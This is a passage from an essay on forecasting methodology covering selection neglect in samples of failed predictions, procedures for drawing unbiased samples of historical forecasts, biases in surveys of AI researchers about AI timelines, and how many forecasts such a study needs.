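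The experiment probably exaggerates how far people's beliefs moved, since a small change of opinion can switch a bet from one founder to the other, but the confidence ratings suggest that the change was not small. The bonus also gave participants little reason to think hard, because very few start-ups are ever worth $1 billion. Lifchits and colleagues point out that popular business books should have a stronger effect, since they add vivid stories and leave out the warnings. They limit their claim to success stories, although they suspect other kinds of example would work the same way. The experiment did not test lists of failed forecasts, which closely resemble the examples it used.

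A more precise warning might work better. In *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022) gave each of 186 students a virtual urn in which 10%, 40% or 60% of the balls were red, each share being equally likely. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls and showed the student every red ball drawn but only about one in ten of the blue ones. The student then guessed the share of red balls in the urn.

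Students who knew this exact rule guessed 60% in 31.3% of cases, close to the correct rate of one third. Students who knew only that some draws were hidden guessed 60% in 53.1% of cases, and students who had no warning did so in 56.6%. The vague warning had almost no effect. Students in all three groups grew more confident as the rounds went on, even when nearly every ball they saw was red and they knew that no urn was more than 60% red.

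People who know exactly how a sample was selected don't always correct for it. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, asked participants to estimate the average of six random numbers after a computer showed them mainly the numbers that agreed with their first guess. Participants were told the selection rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could start, yet many just averaged the numbers on the screen. They made this mistake more often when the arithmetic was harder, which may be why they did worse than the students with the urns. A short reminder to think about the numbers they couldn't see cut the error by about half. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023), in *Everyday econometricians*, also found strong evidence of the mistake in an investment game where people learned from others' results.

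Readers of a catalogue of failed forecasts are at best in the same position as the students who were given the vague warning. Even Cuth, who warned readers that he had collected failures, generalised from them.

### Selection does not show that the forecasters were right

If someone picked a set of failures by hand, the set is poor evidence that the forecasters were biased, but they may still have been biased. In the model, an anecdotal factor of about 3 could come from forecasters whose true factor is 1, 1.5 or even 0.5. Without the anecdotes, the true factor is unknown, and assuming that it is 1 requires other evidence.

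Some of the other evidence does count against the forecasters, because selective retelling can't explain the early dates in the 1972 survey of computer scientists or the launch dates that cultured-meat companies missed.

The number of failures can also be informative if the total number of forecasts can be estimated. Suppose a historian finds ten events that took at least four times as long as forecast. If the forecasters were unbiased and σ was ln 2, only about 2.3% of forecasts would fail so badly, so ten failures would require about 440 forecasts. With a true factor of 1.5, they would require about 130. If the field had made only 50 forecasts, selection could not explain the failures, and the historian should conclude that the forecasters were biased, erratic or both.

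Even an unbiased forecaster may not be much use. A true factor of 1 means only that the errors balance, and with σ at ln 2 they are large. When such a forecaster predicts 20 years, there is about a one-in-three chance that the event will take less than 10 years or more than 40. No correction factor can make this range proportionally narrower, because it multiplies both ends by the same number.

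## What an unbiased sample of forecasts would require

Calculation alone can't recover the forecasts missing from a biased collection, so a sound correction factor requires a better sample. Researchers could draw one from old documents or collect new forecasts in surveys. They can get results immediately from old documents, but many of the forecasts in them are too vague to score. In surveys they can ask precise questions, but they must wait decades to check long-range answers, and survey panels have their own biases.

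### A procedure for drawing the sample

A researcher working from old documents could proceed as follows:

1. Define the population, meaning whose forecasts to study, on what and in which years. One example is every date that scientists gave to committees of the US Congress for new energy technologies between 1970 and 1990. Without a definition, the researcher can widen the search whenever it turns up too few failures, and nobody knows whom the result describes.
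2. Fix a sampling frame that covers the population, such as all the transcripts of those hearings, all the grant proposals an agency received or all the answers to a survey. Proposals should include the rejected ones, because funders may have preferred applicants who promised quick results.
3. Draw documents from the frame at random and read each one in full. Searching for a phrase such as "years away" would bring back the forecasts that people find quotable.
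4. Copy the exact words, with any range, condition and source. Good's 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" and the budgets in the 1976 fusion plan disappear if the researcher records only a year.
5. Include statements that something will not happen before a certain date, and refusals to give a date. Most have no forecast ratio, but counting them shows how much of the profession the ratios leave out.
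6. Write the scoring rules before looking at any outcomes. They should cover what counts as success, which year to use when the forecaster gave a range, and what to do when a condition failed. Simon scored his own predictions afterwards and found almost no mistakes.
7. Give the forecasts to at least two scorers without the speakers' names. People who already think of Musk as unreliable may judge a borderline case more harshly if they know it is his.
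8. Keep the unresolved forecasts, with the time that has passed so far, because dropping them removes the slowest events.

Even this procedure can't show what the witnesses privately believed, since people who testify to Congress often want money from it. A survey comes closer to showing what people believe, because it also reaches those with no reason to speak in public.

Writing the rules first stops a researcher from bending them to fit the results, but it doesn't make them good rules. Mullins's 2018 study followed a publicly preregistered plan, yet Muehlhauser, who had commissioned it, found serious faults in the scoring, which he described in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019). The study treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen in about a certain year. In 1975, for example, a forecaster predicted which antennas deep-space communication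 stations would have in 1985. The stations had those antennas by 1972, so the study recorded an error of 13 years, although the forecaster had not claimed they would be new in 1985.

The same rule failed on forecasts that something would not happen. One document predicted that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. This predicts no date for an event, yet the study gave many forecasts of this kind an error of zero years, as if they had correctly predicted when something would happen. A short trial on forecasts outside the sample would probably have revealed both problems.

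### The obstacles Muehlhauser found

Muehlhauser wanted to know how far a grant-maker should trust forecasts of ten years or more. He looked for large collections of forecasts that someone had already scored, considered scoring others himself, and concluded that he could learn little from either. The table lists his seven reasons and possible ways to address them.

| Obstacle | Can researchers repair it in old forecasts? | What a new study can do |
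|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | Partly, by keeping forecasts that every reasonable reading scores alike | Define the terms or name a judge |
| No reliable record of the outcome | Sometimes, with more searching | Name a data source and a substitute |
| No stated level of confidence | Rarely | Ask for probabilities |
| No simple method to compare with | Only where older data allow a trend line | Record the trend and a poll of non-experts at the start |
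| Weak incentives to be accurate | No | Announce the check and reward accuracy |
| No way to tell why some forecasters did better | Rarely | Assign forecasting methods at random |
| Old questions unlike the ones people now face | Partly, by choosing a similar population | Ask about the decision at hand |

Researchers must deal with vague wording first because they can't score a forecast without knowing what it meant. A 1964 forecast of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 included no definition of "reliable." Another from that year was for a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. If the internet counts as that store, the forecast came true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users. By contrast, anyone can check a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by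 2000.

Discarding the vague forecasts could bias the sample again, since optimists and sceptics may not be equally vague. The researcher should at least report how many vague forecasts each group made.

A new forecast can stay somewhat vague if it names people to interpret it. One question on Metaculus was whether either of two groups would have "fairly convincing evidence" by the end of 2018 that its low-energy nuclear technology produced excess heat. Two named people would decide, and a panel of three physicists would vote if those two disagreed. Forecasters then have to predict how the judges will rule as well as how the technology will perform, and a judge may be unwilling or unable to serve when the time comes.

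Some precise forecasts are also hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. Mullins's team found two sources for the true figure, but the two differed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. A new study can choose its source in advance, though a government agency may stop collecting the figures before the forecast comes due.

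Missing probabilities are harder to restore. In 1961 the US military chiefs gave a planned invasion of Cuba a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote that phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against, but President Kennedy seems to have taken it as encouragement. Some researchers have proposed inferring probabilities from such phrases, but Muehlhauser wanted the method tested more before he relied on it.

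The missing probability affects the forecast ratio too. If an engineer names the year by which she is 90% sure of success, the device should usually arrive sooner, giving a ratio below 1. If she names the year by which she gives success a 50% chance, the ratio should be above 1 about half the time. Someone who averages both kinds of forecast without knowing which is which can't tell what ratio to expect from an unbiased engineer.

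Even a good score is hard to interpret without a simple method to compare it with. Sempere reports in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that experts in a study by Tetlock achieved a Brier score of 0.07 when forecasting slow-changing features of world politics 25 years ahead. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, so lower is better. Sempere thinks 0.07 "isn't terrible", but someone with no knowledge of politics would get the same score by giving every event a 7.6% chance in a set where 7.6% happened.

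A simple rule, such as always saying 0%, can also look more accurate than it is. If a worldwide pandemic has a 2% chance of starting each year, one will start about every 50 years. Sempere points out that until one does, forecasters who say 0% will have a better record than those who correctly say 2%.

As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known long-range studies had ever gone back to check their forecasts. The forecasters may have guessed that nobody would, and it is too late to change their incentives. The remedy is to collect new forecasts and wait, but a 25-year forecast made today will not come due until 2051. Open Philanthropy planned to learn from its own staff's forecasts in this way, although Muehlhauser admitted that most of them were imprecise, because the factors that mattered most to a grant were almost impossible to state precisely or would have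 taken too much effort.

### Who answers a survey

The October 2023 survey of AI researchers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* had an unusually clear sampling frame of about 21,800 people who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2022. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of those addresses, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people (15%) responded.

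When 85% of a population doesn't answer a survey, the answers alone put no limit on the possible error. If all the nonrespondents expected human-level AI later than every respondent did, the true median would be later than any date in the survey. The organisers therefore tried to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they took part. Their invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. They also offered $50 to 5% of the addresses, and extended the offer to everyone after it substantially raised the response rate compared with another 5% who weren't offered it.

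Grace and colleagues then looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers from Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher. Their lower response rate could affect the forecast dates, because people who had taken their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than the others did. But they made up about 39% of those who answered the question, and correcting their share to about 46% would make the overall date only about a year earlier.

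Such checks can't detect a difference of opinion between two people with the same job, sex and region. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI had been less likely to open the survey. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replied that only 10.3% of respondents had thought a great deal about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Those who had thought about it little or very little gave the same median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster as the whole group, 5%. This is a good answer on extinction, but it doesn't test whether the forecast dates were biased.

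Open surveys have less protection against self-selection. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that three-quarters of the volunteers in the AI Digest's survey saw more than a 10% chance that human-level machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announces the next year's version, which lets people answer whichever questions they like. Forecasters tend to pick subjects they know or find easy, which makes them look more accurate than they would on a fixed set. In the 2023 survey, by contrast, an average of 96% of the people who saw a question answered it.

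Choosing forecasters with good records doesn't ensure an unbiased sample either. Sempere's forecasting group, Samotsvety, expected more dramatic change from AI than the forecasters in the 2022 tournament did, though both groups had shown skill on short-term questions.

### How wording shifts the dates

The 2023 survey asked half its participants for the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. It asked the other half for the chance that the milestone would happen within 10, 20 or, usually, 50 years. Both questions measure the same beliefs, and the organisers assigned them at random, so the answers should have matched. But for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the 50% point was 17 years away among participants who gave years and 34 years away among those who gave probabilities.

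If such machines arrive in 2057, the first wording will have a forecast ratio of 2 and the second a ratio of 1, even though the same kind of people answered both. This effect is far larger than the one-year correction for researchers from Asia. AI Impacts (2017) had already found this effect among AI experts and people doing small paid tasks online, but did not establish which wording gave more reliable answers.

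Asking about occupations instead of tasks made an even larger difference. With answers to both wordings combined, the survey gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so the dates should be close. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of almost 70 years. The question about tasks included an instruction, missing from the one about occupations, to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering about occupations, but not about tasks, people were also asked to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

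A researcher who wants to use such answers should give each wording to a random part of the panel and publish the results separately. Averaging them hides how much the wording affected the predicted date. The survey handled answers of "never" better, keeping them in the analysis as 100 million years. The results barely depended on the number chosen.

### A dispute over rapid progress

In 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would, at that point, choose each description as the best match. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute reported as a 23% chance that rapid progress would happen.

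That November, critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think the candidate has a 90% chance of winning the election. Suppose an expert on the panel sees a 25% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. Because the institute scored answers by their squared error, she should predict the average share, which is 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 20%, or 37.5%. Reading that answer as her probability of rapid progress would overstate her belief by half.

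Other panel members may have given their own probability of rapid progress, and at least one said he had misread the question. Nobody can separate the two kinds of answer. The critics also objected that even the slow scenario included a lot of progress, such as robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. They added that panel members could not answer "none of these". The researchers replied that "best match" covered slower outcomes too, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

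The institute accepted the point about probabilities and corrected its report. It had a good reason to ask the question indirectly, because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, but anyone can count the panel's votes. The dispute concerned only one of 18 questions. The institute could have asked experts for both their own probability, which would have been easy to interpret, and a forecast of the panel's verdict, which could have been scored.

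In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a clearer question in two parts. It asked for the chance that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and then for the year they would agree, assuming they did. The median expert gave an 80% chance to the first part and, under the assumption, a median date of 2050, which therefore leaves out a 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Under the same assumption, the experts put a 75% chance on 2065 or earlier. Someone with all these median views would reach an even chance overall only in about 2057, so that is the date to use when scoring this forecast against other forecasts of an even chance.

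### How many forecasts are enough

A random sample doesn't need to be large. Suppose, as in the model of remembered failures, that the logarithms of the forecast ratios follow a bell curve with a standard deviation σ of ln 2. The 95% confidence interval for their average extends 1.96σ/√*n* on each side, where *n* is the number of independent forecasts. To fix the typical ratio to within a factor of 1.25, this must be no more than ln 1.25, so

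*n* = (1.96 × ln 2 / ln 1.25)² = (1.359/0.223)² ≈ 37.

If those 37 forecasts gave a typical ratio of 1.5, the interval would run from 1.2 to about 1.9, which would rule out unbiased forecasters. Estimating the ratio to within a factor of 1.1 would take about 200 forecasts. If the errors vary more, with σ at ln 3, even a factor of 1.25 would take about 93.

Forecasts are rarely independent, however, because those in one document, or from one circle of friends, tend to be wrong together. If forecasts come in groups of *m* and the correlation within a group is ρ, the researcher must multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. For groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 3.7, which raises the required sample from 37 forecasts to about 140, in 14 groups.

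Collecting more forecasts from the same groups hardly helps. Even with an unlimited number from each, the researcher would still need 12 groups. It is more efficient to draw one forecast at random from each of 37 unrelated documents, if that many exist. For forecasts of a single event, such as the first fusion power plant, the correlation may be close to 1.

These figures assume that every predicted event has happened. If some haven't, the researcher can't average the ratios and may have to use the median. The median varies more from sample to sample, so the researcher would then need about 58 independent forecasts instead of 37. Some forecasts will also be impossible to check. Mullins's team could check only 435 of 761, and at that rate a researcher would have to draw about 100 independent forecasts to get 58 that can be checked.
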